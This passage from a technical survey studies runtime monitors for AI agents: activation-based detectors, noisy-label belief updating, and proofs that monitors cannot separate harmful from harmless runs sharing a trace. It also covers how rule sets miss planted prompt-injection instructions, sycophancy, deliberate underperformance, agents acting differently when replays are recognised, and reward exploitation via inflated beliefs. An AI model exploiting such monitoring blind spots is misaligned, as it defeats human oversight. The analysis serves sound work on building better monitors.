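All the predicates so far describe text or actions at the agent's interface. Another approach uses *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word. Customers of a closed model usually don't have access to these.

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) use 23 predicates, such as "making a threat", "building trust" and "payment tools". For each one, they collected a few hundred short texts and had the monitored model revise them while thinking about the concept. They recorded the model's activations and trained a small neural network to recognize the concepts from those activations. Boolean rules then combine the network's outputs. The rule for phishing fires if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click on something, telling someone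 to provide something, or dealing with personal information.

In tests on nine kinds of misuse, the rules averaged 96% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless conversations. They produced almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar topics. On two sets of more general conversations, the false alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. The monitor added less than 1% to the model's running time.

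Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4 as a judge of the text. The two did about equally well on plain examples. When the researchers mixed harmless conversation into the harmful material, GPT-4's detection rate fell as low as 12% in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in all of them. This is good evidence that activations can reveal what a judge reading the text misses, though GPT-4 is old by current standards and a stronger judge might do better.

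People still choose GAVEL's concepts and rules, and a rule can be too broad even if the network recognizes every concept correctly. For example, the rule against election propaganda, as written, fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which would include a neutral guide to voting. GAVEL's rules also ignore the order in which concepts appear, because they depend only on whether each concept has appeared somewhere in the conversation.

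*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) combines learned predicates with temporal operators to monitor machines that use cameras. A predicate such as "object not grasped" is true if a neural network's representation of the current image is close enough to its representation of an example image.

A program can also find the concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to describe another model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses such features to predict, at each step, whether an agent needs to call a tool and whether the risk is low, medium or high.

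*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) turns a language model's features into yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a feature has been active at least once or at least twice in the text. A program then selects the predicates that best separate labelled examples and searches for a short Boolean rule that combines them. Across 24 classification tasks, the rules used an average of 3.8 features and were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that could use all 16,000 features at one layer of the model. A server could run 1,000 of these monitors at once and keep at least 97% of its normal speed.

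An error rate of nearly one in five is too high for most decisions about blocking an agent, but the rules are small enough for a person to inspect. In GateWatch, people supply the labelled examples but don't choose the features, which are described afterwards. Some features of sparse autoencoders have no clear interpretation, so even a short rule that uses them as predicates can be hard to understand.

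## When a predicate is evaluated wrongly

A monitor can have the right predicates and still fail because the labelling function evaluates one of them wrongly. A finite-state machine stores only its current state, not the history of the run, so if a wrong label puts it in the wrong state, later correct labels may not return it to the right one.

To measure the effect, Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with correct labels until they succeeded every time, then corrupted some of the labels by removing or replacing one predicate. In one grid world, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find it. Its success rate fell to 84% with 10% of labels corrupted and to 61% with 30%. In another grid world, a symbol and an arrow show which object to collect and in which room.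 Agents there still succeeded 97% of the time with 30% of labels corrupted, but in every failure they went to the wrong object. If the label is corrupted when the agent first reads the instruction, the machine moves to the state for a different task, and the agent carries out that task even if every later label is correct.

Labels can also reach a monitor corrupted, repeated or out of order, or not reach it at all. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check in these cases. For example, if two labels swap places, a monitor for F coffee ("coffee eventually holds") gives the same verdict, but a monitor for "no refund before approval" may raise a false alarm.

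### A machine whose state is hidden

An agent with a reward machine normally knows the pair (s, u), the state of the world and the state of the machine. Li and colleagues study agents that don't know u. The true labelling function L still determines the rewards, but the agent has no access to L and instead uses a *detector*, which estimates something about the labels from what the agent has observed so far. The detector could be a sensor, a trained classifier or a vision-language model. The agent receives the true rewards during training, but afterwards it has to rely on the detector.

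This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. The pair (s, u) changes as it does in the ordinary product of world and machine, but the agent has only its history h of observations and actions. From this history it can at best calculate a *belief*, a probability P(u | h) for each state u of the machine.

Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector makes no difference to the best achievable behaviour. The detector computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so a good detector makes a policy easier to learn without adding any information. (A second camera would add information, because it changes what the agent observes.)

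Seeing the true labels can improve the best behaviour an agent can achieve, but only if part of the world is hidden from it. Suppose the world is permanently in one of two states that look the same to the agent, and the agent earns a reward at each step for choosing the action that matches the state. Without labels, it can only guess. A single true label that distinguishes the two states would let it choose correctly from then on.

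### Three ways to estimate the state

*Thresholding* treats a predicate as true if its estimated probability is at least 0.5 and as false otherwise. The machine then runs on these rounded labels as if they were correct.

*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability b(u) for every machine state. After each step, the new probability of state u′ is

b′(u′) = Σ_u Σ_σ b(u) P(σ | h) 1[δᵤ(u, σ) = u′],

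where P(σ | h) is the detector's probability for the label σ, and the last factor is 1 if σ moves the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. The formula preserves uncertainty, but it treats the labels at different steps as independent of one another.

*Direct modelling*, which Li and colleagues call temporal dependency modelling, does not evaluate the individual predicates. In most of their experiments, a neural network with a memory learns to predict the machine's state from the whole history, using training runs where the true state is known.

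The methods give different results for a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't tell gold from worthless pyrite and has only a probability that each cell contains gold. For one cell that actually contains pyrite, this probability is 0.6. Thresholding rounds it up, so the robot digs there and heads straight for the depot. For another cell, the probability is 0.3. Under independent updating, the calculated chance of having gold is 30% after one dig, 51% after two and 1 − 0.7^k after k, so the robot keeps digging in the same place. The correct figure stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold in the first place.

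Parac and colleagues describe the same problem in the office. With a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, one alarm means a 65% chance that the robot is at a coffee machine. If the robot then pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell while the sensor fires twice more, an update that treats the steps as independent raises the probability to 88% and then 96%. Neither figure is right under any plausible account of the sensor. The probability should stay at 65% if the sensor always makes the same mistake in the same cell, while Bayes' rule gives 99.5% after the second alarm if its mistakes are independent. The update is correct only if the robot has a new, independent 65% chance of being at a coffee machine at every step, as if the machines moved between steps.

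Independent updating also can't undo an earlier conclusion. Suppose that as soon as some predicate is true, a machine enters a state it can never leave, and the first observation makes the predicate 50% likely to be true. If the next observation proves that the predicate was never true, the probability that the machine is in that state should be zero. The formula can't reduce it below 50%, because no transition leads out of the state.

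### The car and the cleaning robot

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of how these errors affect behaviour. In the first, a car drives through a junction with a traffic light, collects a package and drives home. It earns a reward for the package and another for getting home, but receives a penalty at the end if it has run a red light. Its only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light if it reverses through the junction.

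Suppose the light is red 40% of the time. When the car reverses through, even the best detector can only report a 40% chance of a violation, and thresholding rounds this down to zero. The estimated machine state is the same as if the light had been green. In the experiments, the car learned to reverse through the junction, including on red, because this was faster than waiting. A monitor that used the same threshold would report no violations in 100 such crossings, although about 40 had occurred.

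With independent updating, the car learned to face the light and wait for green. The 40% chance stayed in its belief, and because a crossing is brief, the formula did not count the same uncertainty repeatedly.

The second example is a household robot that must ensure the dishes are washed, the table is cleared and the rubbish is out. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't observe this until it enters the kitchen. In the 2024 version, the robot loses 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and 0.05 for each chore it does, and it receives a reward of 1 for leaving the house with everything clean.

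While the robot is outside, the detector correctly gives each chore a probability of 1/3 at every step. Independent updating treats each step as a new chance, so after t steps it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t that the dishes have been done at some point.

| Steps outside the kitchen | Calculated chance that the dishes are done | Calculated chance that all three chores are done |
|---|---|---|
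| 1 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 17% |
| 5 | 87% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |

The first row has the correct figures, however long the robot waits, because dirty dishes stay dirty until somebody washes them. In the experiments, the robot wandered around outside and never did the chores.

Thresholding works here only by luck. It rounds 1/3 down to "not done", so the robot goes in and cleans. If the residents usually did their own chores, so that the probability was 2/3, thresholding would round up and the robot would have the same reason to stay outside.

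### Results from 2024

Li and colleagues tested all three methods in four environments. The table gives the behaviour that the agents learned.

| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updating | Direct modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
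| Kitchen | Cleans | Stays outside | Cleans |
| Colour matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

On average over eight runs, agents using direct modelling learned about as quickly as an agent with the true labels and earned similar rewards in every environment. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Direct modelling also gave the most accurate beliefs on 100 test runs per environment.

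Outside the mining example, the detectors learned from 2,000 labelled episodes per environment, totalling between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps in each. In the traffic and kitchen tests, Li and colleagues also kept training the detectors on new data while the agent learned, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failures there.

In the colour-matching task, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. Thresholding and independent updating gave poor estimates on random runs, mostly when the car was right at the limit of what counts as touching. The trained agents avoided the problem by driving closer. An agent may not need a sophisticated estimate if it can easily move into a situation that isn't ambiguous.

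A practical drawback of direct modelling is that its training data must include the true state of one particular reward machine. The network that predicts machine states therefore has to be retrained for each new task, whereas a red-light detector can serve any machine that uses the predicate. The network may also perform badly on transitions that are rare in the data. Labels for individual predicates are easier to get. In the traffic environment, even GPT-4o, now an old model, supplied them nearly as well as a detector trained for the purpose.

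### Learning and running machines under noise

The reward machine itself may also be unknown. In October 2026, Parac and colleagues published a method for learning one from unreliable labels:

1. Turn each recorded run into ten possible traces. For each predicate at each step, a program picks "true" or "false" at random, using the probability that the sensor reading implies.
2. Search for a machine with the lowest total cost. Larger machines cost more, and so does every trace that the machine classifies wrongly. Frequent traces carry larger penalties, so the search can ignore a rare trace that a sensor error probably produced.
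3. Train the agent with this machine and independent belief updating. If the beliefs at the end of episodes often disagree with how the episodes really ended, search again.

The last step requires a reliable outside signal, perhaps from a human supervisor, of whether each episode succeeded or failed. The method extends the one in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) from grid worlds to environments with continuous motion.

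In the main experiments, the sensors for the first part of each task were unreliable, so that a detection was right 90% or 80% of the time. Agents with learned machines did as well as agents with handwritten ones on two office tasks, one to fetch coffee and the other to fetch both coffee and mail. An earlier learning method that assumes its labels are correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

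Detection errors do more harm in longer tasks. With 80% detection accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right only 33% of the time, so the agent gets few correctly labeled examples of success.

Unexpectedly, learned machines outperformed the correct handwritten machine on the coffee task when all the sensors were noisy. At every step, possible false detections of coffee and the office slightly raised the probability that the handwritten machine had finished, and the software ended an episode once this probability was high enough. The probability rose more slowly for the learned machines. The best machine for true labels is therefore not always the best for noisy labels.

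Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a vision-language model as the detector. They improve the belief calculation by measuring how often the model gets each predicate wrong on a sample of labelled runs, and by adding facts about what is physically possible. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer can't move the machine straight to the end of the task. The table gives success rates for a simulated robot arm, in percent.

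| Task | Labels at face value | Independent updating | Improved belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |

On three of the tasks, the improved belief recovers all the performance lost to labelling errors. The exception is the only task that requires recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window, which the vision-language model does least reliably. A better detector could improve performance on that task by up to 44 percentage points.

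### Exploitation or bad evidence?

Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the simpler methods tend to "exploit errors in their own model". The car and the cleaning robot didn't benefit from the errors, though the word "exploit" suggests that they did. Their training rewards came from the true labels, so the car was penalized for the red lights it ran and the robot received no reward for staying outside.

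Both agents had sound evidence, but their methods misused it. The robot's detector gave the correct probability at every step, and its method combined these probabilities wrongly. The car's method discarded a correct probability. With the same kind of observations and the same rewards, the agents with direct modelling waited for green and cleaned the kitchen. The robot and the car needed a better estimate of the machine's state. Increasing the penalties might have stopped the car from reversing, but the robot was already losing the full reward.

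The situation is different if the estimated labels also determine the reward, as in both 2026 methods. Parac and colleagues define the reward for finishing the coffee task as the increase in the calculated probability that the task is complete. A robot that goes to the office after one coffee alarm earns about 0.65. If it first pushes against the wall until it gets two more alarms, it earns about 0.96, although nothing in the world has changed. Even a robot that knew whether it had coffee would gain by pushing against the wall. This is exploitation in the ordinary sense, although Parac and colleagues report that the overcounting had little practical effect in their experiments.

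A better-informed agent would only get better at collecting this reward, so the reward has to change. For example, somebody could check the deliveries independently, or the software could count only the first reading in each cell. The second option works in a small grid but is hard to apply when no two camera images are identical. The same concern arises when a language model's mistaken grades serve as rewards.

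One way to tell the two problems apart is to retrain the agent with the true labels as an input and its reward unchanged. If the bad behaviour disappears, the estimate was at fault, and if it persists, the reward is at fault.

### What a perfect detector leaves out

Li and colleagues compared each method with an agent that had the true labels. A detector can at best match this agent. In the kitchen, the true labels show exactly which of the three chores are done. If somebody has left a tap running, the agent will still finish the chores and leave the house, because no label covers the tap. Training a network to predict the machine's state doesn't reward it for representing the tap either, since that state is the same whether or not the water is running.

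High confidence doesn't rule out problems that the list omits. The belief can assign a probability of 100% to the correct machine state while the kitchen floods, because its probabilities cover only the statements on the list.

Improving a detector can remove protection that existed by accident. Suppose the office robot's camera mistakes a stack of papers in a doorway for a decoration, and this makes the robot go around them. An engineer who measured the camera's error rate would find the mistake and correct it, and the robot would then drive through the doorway and scatter the papers.

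## What no rule over the labels can detect

Even with a perfect camera, no rule over the labels can tell apart two label-equivalent runs, such as the same trip with and without papers in the doorway. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose that τ and τ′ are label-equivalent, so trace(τ) = trace(τ′).
2. A monitor over labels is a function M from traces to verdicts.
3. Then M(trace(τ)) = M(trace(τ′)), so both runs get the same verdict.

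The proof doesn't use temporal logic or finite automata. The result holds even if M has unlimited memory or contains a frontier language model, as long as the trace is M's only input. If M makes random choices, both runs have the same chance of each verdict.

A monitor can therefore be right about every run only if no harmful run has the same trace as a harmless one. If two such runs share a trace, the monitor must either miss the harmful one or raise a false alarm on the harmless one. Adding a predicate can solve this because it changes the labels, but making the formula more complicated can't.

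Bollig gives a similar definition for an observer who receives only some of a system's predicates. Two runs are *indistinguishable* to the observer if deleting the hidden predicates makes them identical. The runs must also have the same length, because the observer receives a label at every step, even if it is empty.

Empty labels can carry information. Suppose that going around the doorway adds two moves to the robot's trip from the coffee machine to the office. A monitor can then distinguish the two routes by counting empty labels. But if the software records only the steps on which some predicate holds, both routes give the same record: {coffee}, {office}.

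### A limit on accuracy

The proof does not establish how often a monitor will be wrong, since label-equivalent pairs may be rare. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit in terms of *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad runs that the monitor flags and the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags every run scores 50%, as does one that flags runs at random with a coin toss.

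Let P₀ be the probability distribution of what the monitor receives in good runs, and P₁ the distribution in bad runs. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For traces, it is half the sum of |P₀(λ) − P₁(λ)| over all traces λ.

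The proof is short. If A is the set of traces that set off the alarm, balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)]. Since P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed TV, balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV. A monitor reaches this limit if it alarms on exactly those traces that are more likely in bad runs than in good ones. The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges, and the work's new part is measuring how far real monitors fall below the limit.

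Suppose the robot has a bump sensor, and the label "bump" appears in 30% of bad runs and 10% of good ones. If this is the only evidence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, so no monitor can exceed 60% balanced accuracy. The rule "alarm on a bump" reaches this limit by catching 30% of the bad runs and clearing 90% of the good ones. It would still be hard to use because, if one run in 100 is bad, 10,000 runs would produce about 30 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

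Combining several weak labels can improve detection. With ten independent labels like this one, a monitor that raises an alarm when at least two are true catches 85% of bad runs and clears 74% of good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. If the ten labels always appear together, the best possible balanced accuracy stays at 60%.

Suppose there are papers in the doorway on half of all days, and the robot goes through the doorway on 80% of its trips whether or not papers are there. In 100 trips, it scatters papers 40 times, passes through an empty doorway 40 times and takes the longer way round 20 times. Every harmful run has the same trace as some harmless run, so no trace can prove that the robot scattered papers.

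The trace is still informative. All harmful runs are short, but only two-thirds of the harmless ones are, so TV is 1/3 and the best balanced accuracy is 67%. To reach that accuracy, the monitor has to alarm on every short run, and half of its alarms will be false. The trace gives no statistical evidence only when TV is 0.

Engineers sometimes want harmless twins to exist. In computer security, a system is *opaque* if every secret run looks the same to an intruder as some non-secret run, and *weakly opaque* if at least some secret runs do (*On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems*, 2019). Scattering papers is unintentionally opaque to the office monitor.

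### Where the accuracy goes

A monitor can fall short of 100% for different reasons, and Xu splits the shortfall into three parts. Let H be the set of monitors that someone could build with a given amount of knowledge, and let TV_H be the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) that any of them achieves. For a monitor M in H with balanced accuracy BA(M),

1 − BA(M) = [½ − ½TV] + [½TV − ½TV_H] + [½ + ½TV_H − BA(M)].

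The first bracket is the *irreducible* loss, which comes from the observations themselves. The second is the *knowledge* loss, which arises when the observations contain evidence that nobody with the given knowledge could write a rule to use. The third is the *utilisation* loss, which arises when someone with the same knowledge could have built a better monitor.

The table applies the split to three monitors in the office, with all figures in percent. The second is meant to follow the same rule as the first but flags only 60% of short trips and also flags 30% of long ones. For the third, H contains only monitors that ignore empty labels.

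| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Irreducible loss | Knowledge loss | Utilisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on every short trip | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscounts the steps | 55 | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Ignores empty labels | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 |

More careful counting would help the second monitor, and someone who knew why the length of the trip matters could improve the third. But reducing the 33% that all three lose would require a new observation, such as one from a camera that detects papers.

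Xu measured these losses in nine older language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model checked whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's personal details. In the basic test, a random draw decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to the customer, so TV was 0. All nine models scored about 50%, the best possible result.

Xu then made the leaks easier to spot by using the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. When every leak was of this kind, TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%. Almost all of this loss is utilisation, since any of the models could describe an address. Adding a sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference in the basic test.

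A third test isolated the knowledge loss. The leaks followed a pattern that gave TV = 1, but the pattern depended on which plausible values the experimenter had picked. The models had no way to infer that choice, and they scored 49.8%.

These results suggest that a smarter monitor will not fully make up for a short list of predicates, though many hope it will. It may recover most of the utilisation loss and perhaps some of the knowledge loss. But any model, however capable, would fail Xu's basic test, and would also fail in an office where the robot always took the doorway and the papers were there on half the days.

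### Requirements that take two runs to check

Some requirements can't be checked on a single run, even if every relevant predicate is on the list and every label is correct. Suppose a company requires its refund agent to treat customers the same whatever their names are. The agent refuses one customer's request and grants an identical request from a customer with a different name. If company policy allows either decision, neither run breaks a rule on its own, and the violation can be detected only by comparing the two.

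Computer scientists call such requirements *hyperproperties*. An LTL formula describes a single trace, while a hyperproperty describes a set of traces. Ferguson and colleagues explain how the logic HyperLTL expresses them by adding "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to LTL. With a subscript to show which trace a predicate refers to, the refund requirement becomes

∀π ∀π′. G(request_π ↔ request_π′) → G(refund_π ↔ refund_π′).

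If the requests in any two runs match, the refunds must match too. This is a *2-safety* property, which means two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. Xu puts several concerns about AI systems in the same class, including models that agree with whatever the user seems to believe and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

Xu used the leaked personal details to test whether a monitor can simply imagine the second run. Changing another customer's private data should not affect the answer, so if a second run with different data gives a different answer, there is a leak. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, in percent. The comparison rule specified exactly what the monitor should compare.

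| What the monitor had | Without the comparison rule | With the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5 | 50.4, imagining a second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| One run and the customer's true data | 68.2 | 100.0 |

The models' imagined answers matched the real ones 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible values. The models usually repeated the value they had just been shown. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify the case, which was the only correct answer, they did so 12.6% of the time.

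The remedy worked less reliably for a different 2-safety property, whether an assistant was just agreeing with the user. Here, the second run reversed the user's stated opinion. With both runs and a rule, the monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

Randomness makes runs harder to compare, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. A monitor that flags any difference between runs will flag nearly all of them, so it has to compare something narrower, such as the refund amount. Choosing what to compare creates another short list of things to check, and Xu finds that watching more channels for differences brings more false alarms.

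Small differences also take many runs to detect. If the agent refuses one group slightly more often, no single pair of runs is conclusive. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference in probability. Detecting a difference of one percentage point therefore takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting a difference of ten.

All of this requires rerunning the system with one thing changed. That is practical for a refund agent in a test environment, but harder for a robot in a building where people have since moved the furniture. An agent might also behave differently if it recognizes a replay, as Xu notes, so a comparison that finds no problem is evidence only about the runs that took place.

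### Do unlabelled harms leave labelled signs?

An engineer might accept the theorem and still doubt that it matters much, because real accidents have consequences that could show up in the labels. For example, a robot that scatters papers may slip on them, arrive late or get a complaint.

Bollig describes exactly when this reasoning works for a known kind of error. The observer receives the predicates "p" and "r" but not "error". In a run without an error, every label is {p}. The four systems in the table differ in what happens when an error occurs.

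| What the observer receives | Does the observer learn of the error? |
|---|---|
| {p} at the error and once more, then {r} forever | Yes, two steps after the error |
| {p} forever | Never |
| An empty label at the error, then {p} forever | Yes, from the empty label |
| {p} for any number of steps, then {r} forever | Yes, but there is no limit on the delay |

A system is *diagnosable* if the observer eventually learns of every error. All of these systems are diagnosable except the second, so an error can be missing from the list and still be detectable. But the observer needs a model of the system to infer that an error occurred. An observer who did not know that {r} appears only after an error would learn nothing from seeing it. Designers can supply such a model for faults they have studied. For a harm that nobody has thought of, the trace may contain a sign that nobody can interpret, which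 in Xu's terms is a knowledge loss.

Data from software agents give the objection some support. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each agent message to one of 6 to 42 symbols, depending on the dataset. Most symbols recorded little more than which tool the agent had called. Cho and colleagues built small finite-state machines from the symbol sequences and used them to predict whether the agent had failed its task.

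The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a set of customer-service tasks and about 0.80 on programming tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The order of a few symbols carried a lot of information about whether a run had failed, even though nobody had labelled the cause of any failure.

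Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that scores like these mix easy and hard tasks. A high score can therefore come from differences in task difficulty rather than from information about the run itself. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50 within either task.

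The two teams' results differ sharply when the task is held fixed. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between different tasks or different agents. When they compared runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Stopping a run early saved resources only if the score was about 0.84 or higher. The signs became clearer later in the run and were stronger for weaker agents.

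The evidence on failures is probably the best case for the objection, because an agent that is failing often repeats itself, tries other tools or gives up, and all of this changes the trace. But an agent has no reason to do any of these things when it causes a side effect outside the task, as when the robot scatters the papers but still delivers its coffee on time.

Signs of failure can also appear outside the trace, in the model's internal activations or in the state of the world when the agent finishes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares ways to detect failed customer-service runs. A detector that read the activations had an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 runs, higher than detectors that used the run's structure or text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests cases in which an agent tries to save a change but nothing changes. Two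 verifiers with the full trace flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. A third, which checked the trace against the final state, got a perfect score.

More information doesn't always help, however. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model that read only the agents' full transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations that fixed checks had flagged. In a smaller test with 27 of those violations, it missed 12, and it missed the same 12 when it was also given the server's complete logs. The comparison favours the fixed checks, because it counted only violations they had flagged. But it shows that a monitor with a lot of evidence can miss violations that a short rule catches when applied in the right place.

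Some signs that a monitor could use are accidents of how a test was written. When Xu first wrote the test of leaked details by hand, two frontier models certified that no single answer could reveal a leak. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large numbers. After Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with random draws, several earlier findings disappeared. A monitor that relies on such a sign will look good until the pattern no longer holds.

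The objection is right that a harm without a label may still be detectable. The theorem applies only to pairs of runs with the same trace, and many harmful runs may have distinctive traces. But someone has to know which differences between traces indicate harm, and the measurements give little reason to expect a reliable warning in time to stop the agent.

### What existing rules missed

Three measurements suggest how much handwritten rules miss in practice. They mostly show knowledge losses, where a better rule or reader could have caught more from the same record.

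Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, ran a coding agent on 300 tasks with LivePlan, a monitor that matches the agent's actions against fixed rules and gives it advice when one applies. The agent failed 152 tasks, and no rule ever applied in 35 (23%) of them.

Two experts read the 35 records. In some, the agent had changed the wrong part of the program. In others, it had found the right part but written a faulty or incomplete fix. Its sequence of actions looked ordinary each time, and the mistake was in its reasoning or its code. The 23% probably understates what the rules missed, because a rule that applied in one of the other 117 failures may have concerned something other than the cause of the failure. Cadence, the researchers' own monitor, has a language model read the agent's recent reasoning. Agents with Cadence solved 76 more tasks than the same kind of agent without it, though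 this doesn't show how many of the 35 silent failures it would have caught.

The second measurement tests whether rules written for one setting work in another. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote AgentSpec rules for four groups of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and applied each set to all four groups. Three of the researchers had created AgentSpec, so they had no obvious reason to use it badly, although they were also proposing a new method. The table gives the percentage of planted instructions for which a rule caught the resulting action.

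| Rules written for | Applied to workspace | Applied to banking | Applied to Slack | Applied to travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Banking | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rules caught almost nothing outside the tasks they were written for. This is because a rule about the tool that sends Slack messages has no effect on the tool that sends email, and one company's list of approved recipients is useless at another.

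The researchers attribute the low figures on the diagonal to the agents seldom obeying the planted instructions, which left the rules little to catch. This can't fully explain the workspace results, because the rules written for travel caught more on the workspace tasks than the workspace rules did.

The rules also produced false alarms when the agent ran on a different model, because their lists of approved recipients came from the normal behaviour of one model. Agents running Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B completed only 40% and 10% of harmless Slack runs, respectively.

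A better predicate might have avoided some of this. "The agent calls the Slack message tool" can be true only in Slack, while "the agent sends information to someone outside the company" has the same meaning in all four settings. Each setting would still need its own program to evaluate the second predicate, but the rule could stay the same. Kekatos and colleagues moved their military rules between domains in roughly this way.

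The third measurement tests whether more rules would be enough. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) started with a set of fixed rules for judging agents' commands, then wrote more by hand for cloud services and software development. On examples not used to write them, the new rules raised accuracy from 48% to 56%. They helped most where a recognizable string reveals the danger, as with access keys and permissions in cloud services, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. In three categories where the verdict depends on purpose or destination, accuracy stayed the same, at 29% for databases, 59% for system monitoring and 50% for software packages.

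Yang argues that rules "by construction" can't separate a harmful command from a harmless one when both are the same string. An engineer repairing a fault and a thief might use the same command to read a stored password, so no function of the string can tell the two uses apart. This is label-equivalence for a one-step trace, and it also explains how ContrAgent could miss harmful calls in which every value was legitimate.

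But the argument can't explain most of Yang's measurements. In the same three categories, a language-model judge scored 86%, 78% and 80%. If the harmful and harmless commands had been identical, and the judge had received nothing else, it could not have beaten chance either. It must have used parts of the commands that the rules ignored, or context that the rules did not have. Identical pairs do limit what rules can detect, but these rules scored far below that limit, mainly because of what their author had left out.

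### Does the variety of attacks set a limit?

Another proposed limit depends on how varied the attacks on an agent are. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, groups attacks into patterns, each consisting of some earlier tool calls and a later call that completes the attack. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the shares of attacks that follow each pattern, starting with the most common. The claim is that a monitor with n formulas can catch at most

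Cₙ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If one pattern accounts for 96% of attacks, a single formula could catch 96%. If there are 100 equally common patterns, eight formulas could catch only 8%. Zhang summarizes the variety of attacks by their *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 if all attacks follow one pattern and log₂ m if they are spread evenly over m patterns.

Zhang took a monitor whose eight formulas were learned from attacks on GPT-4o mini and tested it on agents based on eight models. It caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model and 69% on GPT-4o mini, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The more varied the attacks on a model were, the fewer the monitor caught (correlation −0.87). General capability scores did not predict the results. All eight models are now old, and eight is a small sample for a correlation, but the results vary enough that testing a monitor on one model may not show how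 well it works on others.

The proof is much weaker than the data. It assumes that each formula catches exactly one pattern, but a temporal logic formula can catch many. The rule "no refund before approval" catches every run with an unapproved refund, whatever else the agent did first. G ¬decoration covers every route a robot could take to the vase. A single formula that forbids all tool calls would catch every attack, though it would also make the agent useless. A limit on what a set of formulas can catch must therefore account for false alarms, as the total-variation bound does.

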